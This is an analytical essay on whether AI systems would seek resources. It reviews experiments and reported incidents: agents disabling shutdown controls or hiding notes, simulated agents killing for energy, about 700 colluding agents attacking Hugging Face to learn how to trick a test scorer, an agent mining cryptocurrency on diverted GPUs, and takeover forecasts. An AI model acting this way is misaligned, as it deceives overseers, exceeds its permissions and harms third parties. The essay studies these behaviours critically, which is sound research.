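On 3 August 2026, Texas Governor Greg Abbott stopped new data centres from connecting to the ERCOT grid until regulators had audited them all. Earlier that summer, he had told regulators to make data centres pay for their own electric infrastructure and to ensure that the centres lowered residents' bills. According to Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit* (2026), the audit covers each project's financing, ownership, power and water use, and effects on its neighbours. ERCOT postponed its study of the first batch of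 connection requests.

According to the National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026), the pause may not cover projects in about 50 Texas counties outside the ERCOT region, or those that generate all their own power. Developers who generate their own power would probably burn gas, shifting some of the competition from the grid to the fuel supply. Binder similarly argues that if one state banned robots, the construction would move to a neighboring state.

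Cobler (2026) reported in *Data center audit lacks specifics even as Gov. Abbott, industry leaders tout* that policy watchers doubted the audits would do much to curb growth. Industry leaders welcomed the audit, which supports those doubts, since serious developers gain if regulators clear speculative projects out of the queue. Three months later, *How Power Grid Delays Are Reshaping Data Center Deals* (Furman, Zavodnick and Brum, 2026) still opened with the governor's order.

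### Signs that machines no longer need people

Cotra wants researchers to map every step of AI production and count the people it requires, then track how the count falls. She thinks it matters a great deal whether a million workers are essential or only a thousand, because an AI system could find or coerce a thousand helpers much more easily.

Lee would watch the number, cost and repairability of humanoid robots. If robots improved quickly but stayed bolted to factory floors while people carried parts to them, he would conclude that people were still essential. Cotra would count automation by either humanoid robots or specialised machines. She seems right that specialised machines could greatly reduce the number of workers, though Lee's concern about the last few tasks would remain.

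A chip plant that ran overnight without staff would be weak evidence that industry can run without people, since its suppliers might employ thousands. The evidence would be much stronger if a power station, its fuel supply and the makers of its spare parts all ran for a year with nobody on site, or if robots restarted a grid after a blackout without human help. Engineers could also compare the number of robots each robot helps to build in a year with the rate at which robots wear out.

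Cotra expects a period when nobody can tell whether the few remaining workers are essential. A long strike or an evacuation during that period would let engineers see which machines stopped and how soon.

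## What AI agents have sought so far

Machines can't yet run a power grid or a chip plant by themselves, but AI agents already write and run code, spend budgets and use other people's computers. The resources these agents seek are some evidence of what later systems would value. Researchers can study what agents seek through experiments where an agent can get a resource only by breaking an instruction, and through the logs of agents that did something their developers never intended.

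### Seven office tasks

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave agents seven tasks of the kind a company might hand to a remote assistant. The agents worked by typing commands into a computer. Each task had an approved procedure and a shortcut that policy normally forbade.

| Resource at stake | Approved procedure | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Compute (one task) | Use the assigned account or ask for priority | Submit the job under a more privileged account |
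| Money (two tasks) | Ask for an extension, or reconcile the accounts | Move another team's credits, or shift funds into a restricted reserve |
| Continued running (three tasks) | Save the work and ask for more time, or pause | Disable the controls that would stop a machine, a training run or a software release |
| Memory (one task) | Leave notes in the official queue | Hide notes for future sessions |

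Ten models did every task in eight versions, three times each, for 1,680 runs in all. A program then checked the state of the computer, so the result didn't depend on an agent's account of its reasons. The agents took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. Two of Google's Gemini models took it in 17% of their runs, about 57 of the 86 cases, and the other eight models took it in about 2% of theirs. Two of the eight versions permitted the shortcut, so some of the 86 cases may not have broken any rule.

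The rate rose most when the researchers blocked the approved procedure, leaving the shortcut as the only way to finish. It was 15.7 percentage points higher than in the standard version, or 33 more runs out of 210. Describing the task as critical had no comparable effect. This looks like derived demand, since the agents sought the resource mostly when they couldn't do the task without it. The experiment can't show whether they would have taken more than the task required, because extra credits or computing time would not have helped them.

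### One model at sixteen stages of training

If instrumental convergence holds for language models, training them by rewarding results should make them more inclined to seek power. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested this on OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small model whose developers published copies from many stages of its training. It used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks from *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He et al., 2025). GPT-4o scored each answer from 0 to 1 for reasoning aimed at goals such as evading shutdown or self-copying, and the researchers counted answers that scored 0.5 or more.

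| Stage of training | Answers showing such reasoning |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25% |
| After learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 38% |
| Step 200 of training on problems with checkable solutions | 46% |
| Step 800 | 22% |
| Final release | 12% |

Between the first row and the last, 13 tasks stopped producing such reasoning and 3 started. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 50, so the fall is probably real. The rate also fell in a larger model from the same family, from 36% to 22%.

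The peak at step 200 is less certain. A second grader, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the answers there, barely above the 50% expected if both had graded at random. InstrumentalEval also provides little evidence about which resources a model would value. Its six categories are evading shutdown, breaking into computers, running copies, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. None is about energy or materials, and writing about copying itself doesn't mean a model has done so.

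### Worlds where agents run out of energy

Simulations let agents respond to scarcity, though only inside a program. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation of creatures that forage on a grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stand still, gains 50 from food, and dies when its energy runs out. The researchers gave the agents no goal but listed the possible actions, including sharing energy, reproducing, and killing another agent to take its energy.

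In the harshest test, two agents stood next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attacked in 50%. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, shared its energy in 83% of trials. Killing the other agent could at most double an agent's remaining time, but the agents couldn't see far enough to know there was no food.

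When Masumori and Ikegami added a sentence telling the agents that they were players in a simulation game, GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17%. They take this as a sign that the earlier attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But the percentages and the spread of the sharing results are consistent with only six trials per model, which would mean a drop from five attacks to one. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in 12. Masumori and Ikegami also say that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked.

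In another test, agents had to fetch treasure that lay beyond a zone of deadly poison. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku always went for the treasure when the way was safe, but only a third of the time when it wasn't. This looks like self-preservation overriding an order, but turning back may not have made the task less likely to succeed. The models that always obeyed got only about half as far as agents on a safe route, which suggests that the poison killed them before they reached the treasure.

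Another result bears more directly on whether demand has a limit. In a world with plenty of food, agents running on GPT-4.1-mini stopped exploring once they had enough energy and could not reproduce further, while agents running on GPT-4o, given the same instructions, kept exploring.

Later simulations vary in how strongly they push agents towards survival.

- *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025) ran 11 models through 570 simulations. Its instructions told each agent "Your primary goal is to survive by maintaining your personal power", so a grab for power was obedience.
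- *Survive at All Costs* (2026) offered models under threat a choice between two strategies. It asked for one explanation to show users and another of their "true inner thoughts", which practically invites a model to write a double-dealing character.
- In *TerraLingua* (2026), the agents knew how much energy and life they had left, and some took energy from others. They could also turn energy into offspring with slightly altered personalities, which supplies the variation that selection needs.
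- *The Energy Society* (2026) tied survival to something real, the amount of text a model generates, which costs computing power. When agents competed, some gave the others self-serving advice.
- The agents in *AI Agent Economics* (2026) needed energy to keep operating and had no instructions to trade. They produced things, exchanged resources and gave one another temporary support.

In the last of these, agents short of energy traded for it, which fits the view that prices and property would decide the outcome. But Masumori and Ikegami's agents, also short of energy, sometimes killed for it, so the results depend heavily on the rules of each world.

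*Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) removes survival as a goal and trains agents to maximise their control over what happens next. In a game world, the agents gathered wood, saplings and tools, and learned to fight off enemies. This is good evidence that an agent that values keeping its options open will collect materials. Thorstad disputes that agents with ordinary goals value keeping their options open, and the experiment doesn't settle this because its designers gave the agents that goal.

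### Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on cybersecurity problems, some of which were impossible to solve. About 1,200 agents that should have been working separately exchanged messages to help one another cheat, and 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research studied about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning.

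*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarizes their findings on motive. The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Others wanted solutions to particular tasks, or credentials and infrastructure that the group could share. Agents had found a way to produce correct answers within hours, but they mistakenly assumed that the scorer would fail anyone who had clearly cheated, which made information about the scorer valuable to them.

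In their plans, the agents treated the scorer and the activity logs as threats, because either might keep them from getting the score. They wanted the data at Hugging Face, but nothing in the summary suggests that they cared about the company, its staff or its customers. Greenblatt adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, even while they were trying to deceive the scorer.

Some agents deliberately ended their own runs so that others could learn how the scorer responded. This is consistent with instrumental convergence, which treats continued operation as a means to an agent's goals, but it counts against the simpler view that agents always try to keep running. An agent with little chance of passing its own test loses little by stopping, and the information gained could help hundreds of others.

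The evidence on motive has limits. An agent's written reasoning may not show what caused its behaviour. The transcripts cover only 7 to 13 July, though OpenAI says agents had used unsanctioned message boards since May. Most of the activity came from an internal model that the investigators call "highly persistent", so its conduct may not be typical. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the three investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the data. That model was itself responsible for roughly 5% of the activity, and the investigators weren't confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

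### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper by a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, is the source of news reports that an AI agent started mining cryptocurrency during training. Mining means using processors to run calculations that earn digital coins. The team was training the agent, called ROME, by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers.

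The developers first suspected a break-in, but when they compared the times of the alerts with their own records, they found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code. They report that the agent opened an unauthorised connection to an outside machine and diverted graphics processors to cryptocurrency mining. It had not been prompted to do this, and its tasks didn't require it.

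The developers' account supports the story but leaves the agent's motive unclear, because it omits the amount mined and who would have received the coins. If the coins would have gone to a wallet that the agent could spend from, this would be a clear case of an AI system seeking money. If not, the agent may just have run a familiar kind of program, since the web has plenty of text about mining on other people's servers.

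Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) linked the episode to warnings about instrumental goals. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* instead described it as a side effect of training, in which the agent drifted into mining as a way to get a high score. But if the tasks didn't need mining, it's unclear why mining would have raised the score.

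### Did any agent seek something physical?

Real agents have sought things that a program can reach through a computer, while energy and wood appear only in simulations.

| Sought | Main evidence | Apparent purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Reasons stated in the Hugging Face transcripts | Fooling the scorer, solving tasks |
| Credentials and infrastructure | The same transcripts, less often | Use by the group |
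| Compute | The developers' account of ROME | Mining |
| Money | The same account, if the coins were the aim | Unknown |
| Continued running | Attacks and refusals in simulations | Avoiding removal from the simulation |

No agent in these cases tried to acquire land, water, machinery or a power station. An agent could have tried only indirectly, by buying something online or persuading a person to act, and it had little reason to. The Hugging Face agents ran for hours or days, while a data centre takes a year or two to build. Their electricity was already paid for. Diverting a server with eight advanced chips for a day would use about 245 kilowatt-hours, worth some $15 at $60 a megawatt-hour.

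The absence of physical demands is weak evidence about which of the three views is right, because a system that would eventually seek all land and one that would never seek any would behave alike in a short test.

Experiments that give agents more freedom haven't found that agents want possessions either, but the experiments weren't designed to test this. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) describes 18 runs in which agents had no task. The agents developed habits that differed from model to model, which the paper attributes mainly to training on human writing. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) had 20 models choose between tasks and then do the one they chose. The models avoided tedious work, favoured tasks that resembled what they write when left to write freely, and preferred technical jobs to jobs in real estate.

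These preferences grew stronger in more capable models, and the models' training objectives don't explain many of them. Final goals might arise in the same unplanned way. A liking for one kind of writing is harmless in a chatbot, but a powerful system that always sought more of that writing would need chips and electricity, just as it would to calculate more digits of pi.

### What the models had read

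Language models learn from web text that includes science fiction about power-hungry machines and much of the research on AI risk. An agent that grabs resources might be imitating that text. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training four versions of a model from scratch and varying the text about AI in the training data. In two versions, about 1% of the text was invented documents about AI systems, which behaved badly in one version and well in the other. Each model then chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, where the bad choice offered something useful for many goals, such as resources or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often each model made the bad choice.

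| Training text | Scenarios like those in the invented documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model guessing at random would choose badly half the time, so the change from 45% to 51% is weak evidence that grim stories make models worse, and the change disappears in the other scenarios. Good examples had a much clearer effect, which lasted through later training. After that training, with both models instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one that had read good examples chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary one 34%.

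Training data therefore explains much of what these tests measure, and developers can change it. But the model trained on little text about AI still chose badly in a fifth to a third of cases, so such text doesn't explain everything. An agent that seizes processors also does its victims the same harm whether or not it learned to do so from its training data.

### Trying hard, or seeking power

On a sceptical reading, these agents wanted little beyond finishing their tasks. *Instrumental Choices* found that most models almost never took the shortcut, and that blocking the honest route increased shortcut-taking far more than raising the stakes did. The simulations that show the most violence gave agents a list of actions that included killing. At Hugging Face, agents went to great lengths for something worthless outside the test. A commenter on Cotra's post about the incident suggested that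 the system was just trying very hard to complete its task, and that hiding information or influencing the evaluator can help with that.

Cotra, one of the investigators, found the incident much more alarming than those of six months earlier. Mother Jones quotes her as writing that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She doubts there will be another warning before it's too late.

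Her alarm doesn't depend on the agents wanting power for its own sake. A test score is a minor goal, but pursuing one led 700 agents to act against a real company. The commenter's explanation describes instrumental convergence, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. An agent that will do almost anything to finish a task is dangerous whenever the task is badly chosen or impossible.

The readings differ on whether agents would keep seeking resources after finishing a task. If they would stop, people can limit their demand by setting limited tasks that can be finished honestly. If they would go on collecting access, money or computing time, better tasks wouldn't help much. The two incidents can't settle this, because training and test runs end whatever the agent does. An experiment could test it by leaving agents running after they finish, with extra computing time available that they don't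 need.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to investigate why an agent misbehaved as well as what it did. They would ask whether particular training runs had rewarded the misbehaviour and whether the agent would have gone further in other circumstances. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months. ROME's developers could start by checking their existing records to see whether episodes with mining earned more reward than those without.

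## Homes, money, culture and other assets with no clear use to a machine

In the experiments and incidents so far, AI agents sought things that a program can use, and none tried to get a house, a gold bar or a temple. Such things make up much of people's wealth and much of what they would grieve to lose. An AI system with no use for them might leave them alone, clear them off land it needs, or let them fall apart.

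### Where seven kinds of asset stand

The table assumes a system that chooses its own means of pursuing an open-ended goal unrelated to people, such as computing digits of pi.

| Asset | Usual standing | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Houses | Ignored, or in the way near power lines | Needing workers who live nearby |
| Crops and livestock | Ignored, on land that may be in the way of panels | Needing to feed those workers |
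| Gold | Wanted, in small amounts | Needing to pay people who accept it |
| Art | Ignored | A goal of studying human work, or a deal with people who prize it |
| Heritage and holy sites | Ignored, or in the way | Needing the goodwill of worshippers |
| Languages | Ignored | A goal of persuading or predicting their speakers |
| Wild nature | Ignored where it is remote, wanted as fuel by a system in a hurry | A goal such as restoring a forest |

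In a June 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas of Google DeepMind and Phil Trammell of Epoch AI, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued that a house gets its value from being on land close to other people. He also argued that houses are unusually ill-suited to producing AI or robots. Salvaging their materials wouldn't be worth the money either. A typical American house contains roughly 200 kilograms of copper, worth about $2,000 at $10 a kilogram, and knocking the house down costs several times that. Houses are still at risk because of their location. Towns cover only about 1% of the world's habitable land, but they sit where power lines, railways and ports meet.

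Gold is useful in electronics because it conducts well and doesn't corrode. Electronics makers use about 270 tonnes a year, and people have already mined roughly 215,000 tonnes, enough for about 800 years at that rate. An AI system might therefore take the gold from one vault and have no use for the rest.

Paintings and shrines could matter to an AI system for as long as it needed something from the people who love them. It might route a cable around a burial ground to avoid a protest, then stop making such detours once protests could no longer hurt it. Languages die when parents stop teaching them to their children, and speakers of small languages would have one more reason to switch if the machines they dealt with every day worked well only in a few large ones.

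### Money while it lasts

Money differs from the other assets because it has value only while people accept it. For a system without robots, it could be among the most useful things to own. A billion dollars would hire 20,000 people for a year at $50,000 each, and they could go where a program can't. But the money would be an entry in a bank's records, which the bank could freeze. People's own money could also be a threat to the system, since they could spend it on building a rival.

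Later, the same billion might buy nothing the system wanted. If it ran its own mines and power stations, it would have no suppliers to pay. If the human economy had collapsed, nobody would have anything to sell for dollars.

A system that foresaw this would have reason to spend early and to borrow. If it borrowed $100 million for a year at 5% to buy chips, and thought there was a 60% chance that courts would still be able to collect the debt, it would expect to repay 0.6 × $105 million, or $63 million. Lenders couldn't tell much from heavy borrowing to buy hardware, because an ordinary company that was optimistic might do the same.

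Machines that traded with one another would probably still want some kind of money. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes how they might replace ours in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). A robust agent-agnostic process is one that continues regardless of who carries out each step, such as competition between firms.

In Critch's story, firms hand their management to software because they would otherwise fall behind. The automated firms in materials, construction and utilities begin to trade mostly with one another, and they switch to digital currencies because banks are too slow for them. Regulators then lose the records that would have shown them what the firms were doing. In another version, the banks automate and keep up, but countries that demand detailed reports lose business to countries that don't. In both versions, people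 can no longer trace the money. They also struggle to make a legal case against the firms, because the firms are still selling them plenty of cheap goods.

### Knowledge, labour and trust

Some assets that look worthless to a machine would be valuable for a while. Geological surveys, repair logs and scientific papers could save a new system years of experiments. Once it had copied them, it could ignore the originals and would have no reason to maintain the libraries that hold them. The world has perhaps 130 million different books, and at a megabyte of text each, they would fit on five of today's largest hard drives.

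AI systems would value chip-plant engineers for their know-how, which is harder to copy, but the engineers would also be a threat because they could help build a rival.

Human labour may lose its value to machines sooner than wages suggest. Patel points out that AI-run production might become so fast and precise that a human worker would slow it down or spoil the result. Trammell agrees, citing a model in which the quality of each step affects the value of the whole product. Suppose a batch worth $1 million takes ten steps and is lost if any of them fails. Machines get each step right 99.9% of the time, so about 1% of batches fail. If a person who is right 98% of the time takes over one step, 2.9% of batches fail. The extra failures cost an average of about $18,800 a batch, so the factory would not hire her even if she worked for free.

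People's trust is valuable to an AI system as long as they can refuse it something. An operator who trusts a system gives it passwords, budgets and less supervision, all of which would be hard to get without that trust. One exposed lie could end the trust, so even an indifferent system would have reason to be honest at first.

### The letter to a successor

People and wild nature may hold information that nobody could recreate. *Epistle to the Successor* (Chakrabarti, 2025), an open letter to future AI systems, uses this idea in an argument about option value, the value of keeping a choice open. It expands a 2023 letter by the economist James Miller and three co-authors.

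1. A system that is about to turn planets into computers will learn far more than it knows now.
2. It may then discover a reason to want living people and a working biosphere.
3. Restoring them would probably cost more than keeping them, and restored people would be less inclined to trust the system that had destroyed their ancestors.
4. So it should keep them, or at least make sure first that it can bring them back.

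Chakrabarti suggests that an AI system might preserve people because they are an example of an intelligent species that evolved, which could help the system if it later met another. People may also handle information in ways that complement a machine's. *Economic Topology, ASI, and the Separation Equilibrium* makes a similar case for keeping a moderately prosperous humanity in a kind of nature preserve, as insurance against unknown risks.

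The strength of the argument depends on four quantities. Let *K* be what the system gains by clearing the living world now, *p* the chance that it later finds a use for it, *V* the value of that use, and *R* the cost of rebuilding. If the use turns up after the clearing, the system either goes without *V* or pays *R*, whichever is smaller. It therefore does better to wait only if

*p* × min(*V*, *R*) > *K*.

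If *K* = 1, *V* = 500 and *R* = 50, a 3% chance of finding a use is enough to save the biosphere, since 0.03 × 50 = 1.5, which is more than *K*. If better technology makes rebuilding easier and *R* falls to 20, the product falls to 0.6 and the system clears the biosphere. The argument therefore weakens as the system becomes more capable, which is when people would need it most.

An AI system's reason to preserve something is strongest when nobody has recorded it. Biologists have named about 2 million species and think several times as many exist. A species that dies out before anyone sequences its genome can't be recreated. But recording takes few resources, so a careful system might sequence the species in a forest and then burn the forest.

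A sample of people would also be enough to study. Three hundred people chosen at random carry 600 copies of the human genome, so the chance that none of them has a gene variant found in 1% of copies is 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 1 in 400. Studying how societies work would take more people, but far fewer than eight billion, and they wouldn't need to be free. The system could also learn something new that made it want people gone, and clearing the land early to build computers might help it learn faster.

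Chakrabarti concedes much of this, writing that a capable reader would probably already know these arguments and be able to refute them, and that nobody can predict such a reader's goals. Chakrabarti also hedges on the third step, writing in the letter only that keeping the biosphere might take fewer resources than restoring it, and calls the effort probably quixotic. The argument gives a patient, uncertain system a reason to avoid irreversible actions, but that reason is much weaker for a system racing a rival.

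### Harm that nobody intends

Most of what people rely on needs constant upkeep, so neglect can harm them as much as an attack. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), Critch separates the industries needed to make and maintain machines (mining, materials, construction, utilities, manufacturing and freight) from those that serve people (health care, farming, education, entertainment and environmental protection). He expects the industries that serve people to decline as the others grow. He gives a 50% chance that this would eventually wipe out humanity through pollution, resource depletion or war, on top of a 35% chance that people would already have lost control of one of the first very capable systems.

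These are one man's forecasts. One objection is that firms' shareholders wouldn't want their own machines to poison them. Critch replies that between 1% and 10% of people would accept being replaced, and would gain power by helping it happen. He bases this partly on conversations with hundreds of colleagues in AI, whose views are a poor guide to those of shareholders in general. He proposes that people keep economic power by building up the industries that care for them. But those industries buy their electricity, steel and freight from the other group, so they could still be outbid.

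The damage could start with small savings. The scrubber that removes sulphur from a coal station's smoke uses 1% to 2% of the station's electricity, and an owner that didn't care about people's lungs would gain that electricity by switching the scrubber off. Chip factories destroy most of the nitrogen trifluoride they use before it escapes, but a system that didn't care about climate change could skip that step. The gas warms the climate about 17,000 times as much as the same weight of carbon dioxide.

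Clean air is of some use to machines, because dust reduces the output of solar panels and acid gases corrode circuit boards. But filtering the air that enters one building is cheaper than cleaning the air of a whole region.

Critch's 2021 story ends with the depletion of farmland, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen, which people need and machines don't. Oxygen is by far the least urgent of these. The atmosphere holds about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ kilograms of it, and burning every living thing on Earth would use up only about 0.1%. People in La Paz, high in the Andes, live with about a third less oxygen than people at sea level. The carbon dioxide from that much burning would cause serious harm long before oxygen ran short.

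### A city's chlorine

Drinking water could fail much faster, possibly because of a factory that few people have heard of. Most large water systems use chlorine to kill germs. A city of a million people that uses 300 litres a person each day, with 2 milligrams of chlorine in each litre, needs about 600 kilograms of chlorine a day. Making it takes an average of about 63 kilowatts, the power that six AI servers use. The city could lose its chlorine even though this demand is too small to matter to any AI system.

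1. Machines take over most jobs, people earn less, and they build fewer houses. The makers of plastic pipes and window frames, who are the biggest buyers of chlorine, cut their orders.
2. Water treatment uses only about a twentieth of all chlorine, which is too little to keep the factories open. A plant that makes 1,000 tonnes a day has a grid connection of more than 100 megawatts, so its owner sells the site to a data-centre operator.
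3. Water utilities use up their stocks, which last a few weeks.
4. The city tells everyone to boil their water. Boiling five litres a day for each person takes about 19 megawatts, some 300 times the power that making the chlorine did.
5. People who can't pay for the extra energy drink the water as it comes, and some of them die.

Nobody in this chain wishes anyone harm, and each sale makes sense to both parties. Parts of the chain have already happened. In June 2021, an electrical failure at one chemical plant in Longview, Washington, left water utilities in the region short of chlorine, and some asked customers to use less water. When cholera reached Peru in 1991, poorly chlorinated city water helped it spread, and the disease killed nearly 3,000 people there that year.

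The chain could break at several points. The factories that make chlorine from salt also make caustic soda, which aluminium refiners need. If machines wanted the aluminium, the plants would stay open and people could have the chlorine for almost nothing. A city could also make its own disinfectant from salt water, using about twice as much electricity. So the outcome would depend on whether people saw the closure coming and still had their own money, equipment and electricity. But many neglected things could fail at once, and a city can improvise only a limited number of replacements in a few weeks.

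### Goods that people want from other people

Even if machines could make everything, people might still pay for things because a person made them. Imas calls this part of the economy the relational sector and includes nurses, teachers and baristas in it as well as artists. In *What will be scarce?* he describes an experiment he ran with Graelin Mandel, in which people bid on art prints. A print by a human artist was worth 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, and an AI-made print was worth 21% more. He told Patel that the number of copies made no difference to the AI print, which is a stronger claim than his own figures support.

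Imas also draws on research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute more than three-quarters of past shifts between farming, industry and services to people getting richer. As incomes rise, he expects more spending to go on goods that people help make or provide. Trammell doubts this. He says an economist in Mongolia in 1400 might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yoghurt and yurts they wanted and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Instead, people found new things to buy, and the share they spend on singers has stayed negligible.

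Both are describing what people would pay for, so which of them is right matters little for the value of human assets to AI systems. When asked about an autonomous AI with its own interests, Imas said he had no reason to expect it to prefer dealing with humans.

People who trade with one another also need money from outside the group. Suppose they spend 80 cents of every dollar on one another's services and 20 cents on machine-made goods. Each dollar they receive as rent or a dividend then supports 1/(1 − 0.8), or 5, dollars of human income as they spend and re-spend it. If no outside money comes in, what they have gradually goes to the machines' owners, and even excellent potters and nurses have to grow their own food.

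### Tastes learned from human writing

Language models learn from human writing, much of which praises art, wilderness and old buildings, and they might pick up some of these tastes. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) asked people and AI models to judge how well passages matched a literary style. With correct labels, people chose the AI's passage 47.8% of the time. When the labels were swapped, so that the AI's text was marked as human, they chose it 61.5% of the time. AI judges showed the same bias towards the "human" label, even when the other label read "written by an award-winning AI".

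Other experiments found that language models favour AI. *AI-AI Bias* (2024) had models recommend one of two products, one described by a person and the other by a language model. They consistently favoured the product described by the language model, though only slightly when the older GPT-3.5 had written the description. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) changed only the title of a job to one related to AI, and the models' salary estimates rose by about 10%.

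These findings are compatible. A model may have learned that people admire human authorship, and so favor work labeled as human, while also being more likely to approve of prose like its own. None of the experiments required a model to give anything up, so they can't show that it would do so for a painting or a forest.

A system that inherited a taste for human stories might still keep only a few favourite writers, or write the stories itself, just as the agent in the two-region model rewrote the region it cared about.

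A better test would measure how much time an agent would give up to act on the taste. In a simulated company, researchers could give an agent a long task and a fixed amount of storage, and let it finish sooner by deleting the only recordings of a dying language. They could then vary how much time the deletion saved to find when the agent stopped sparing the recordings. They would have to leave out any instruction to protect the recordings. They would also need runs with worthless files of the same size, since an agent might be wary of deleting anything.

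## What it would cost an AI to leave people what they need

Whether an AI system would clear people off land it needed depends partly on how much it would gain by doing so. The sparing cost is what the system gives up by leaving people the resources they need. In the two-region model, this is *v* − *u*, and the agent protects people only if its concern for them, Δ, is at least that large. Writers on both sides mostly accept that the system would be giving up a minute fraction of what a spacefaring system could eventually own, but they disagree about whether it would have even a slight reason to do so.

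### A billionth or less

Christiano, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that an AI system would gain between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion of its resources by killing people. Most of this gain would come from avoiding a delay, because a system that kept Earth livable would have to expand more slowly. He guesses the delay would be closer to a month than a year.

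A system that delays loses the galaxies that the expanding universe carries out of reach while it waits. A ship leaving now at almost the speed of light could reach places up to about 16.5 billion light years away, and that radius shrinks by about one light year every year. The volume within reach therefore shrinks by roughly 3 parts in 16.5 billion a year. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) gives the loss as about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a month's delay loses one part in 60 billion, and Christiano's range corresponds to delays of between two days and five years.

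Christiano then compares this with how people spend such small fractions of their own wealth. A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100. Humanity spends far more than that on preserving the environment, on treating fictional characters well, and on respecting gods that the people paying are fairly sure don't exist. He concludes that even a very slight preference for or against human survival would outweigh the resources at stake.

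### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, argues that a superintelligence wouldn't spare Earth just because it would give up very little by doing so. A system that enclosed the Sun would lose 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's light by leaving a gap for Earth. The same fraction of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, then owned is $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. In the companion pages to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that you could easily keep a pile of 41 stones in your house, but you don't. A superintelligence would leave humans the 800 gigawatts their bodies run on only if it preferred that to any other use of the power.

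Yudkowsky's fraction resembles Christiano's, but it is a share of the Sun's light, while Christiano's is a share of everything the system could ever reach, perhaps 10²¹ stars. For a system that got that far, the Sun would be negligible, so the gap in the collectors would matter mainly while the system was still confined to the solar system. Almost all of the long-run loss comes from the delay at the start.

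Readers of the post pointed out that Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, more than a million times $77, so anyone who expected him to spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. Yudkowsky's narrower claim is that if Arnault gave $77 each to causes picked at random, he would run out of money after about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible causes than that. Others replied that humanity would not be a random cause to a system that people had built. The system would find us already here and would have to decide what happened to us. Asking it not to take something is also a smaller request than asking for a gift.

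One reader pointed out that Earth makes up about 0.2% of the solar system's planetary mass, and that people set aside a larger share of land as national parks. Another replied that parks are mostly on land of little value, and that people have driven many species extinct. Earth would be valuable to an AI system that had just started out here.

Yudkowsky's billionaire example shows that wealth doesn't create a motive to give, which is all he uses it for. It can't show that an AI would lack that motive, and Christiano never argued from wealth alone.

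### Sparing people because it pays

The system might also do better with people than without them. Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies economists' work on constraining powerful rulers to a superintelligence that wants as much as it can get. In a simple model, the superintelligence stops short of taking everything under what Thompson calls "surprisingly weak conditions". He draws partly on the idea that a ruler with a stake in everything his subjects produce has a reason to let them keep producing, unlike a bandit who passes through once and takes even the seed corn.

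A system that takes part of what people produce has reason to leave them in place only as long as that share is worth more to it than their land. Suppose people produce 10 units a year on some piece of land and the system can take 4 of them without ruining the place. If its own machines would yield 3 units there, after subtracting what it takes to build and run them, it leaves the people in place. If they would yield 5, it clears the land. Yudkowsky doubts that people could use $77 of sunlight to make more of what a superintelligence values than the superintelligence could make itself. He is probably right about a mature system, but a young one that still needed engineers and miners would gain more by leaving people in place.

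### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research estimates the probabilities of three ways people might die, assuming that misaligned AI systems have already taken over.

| Cause | Estimate for mass death | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The systems want to kill people, or change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
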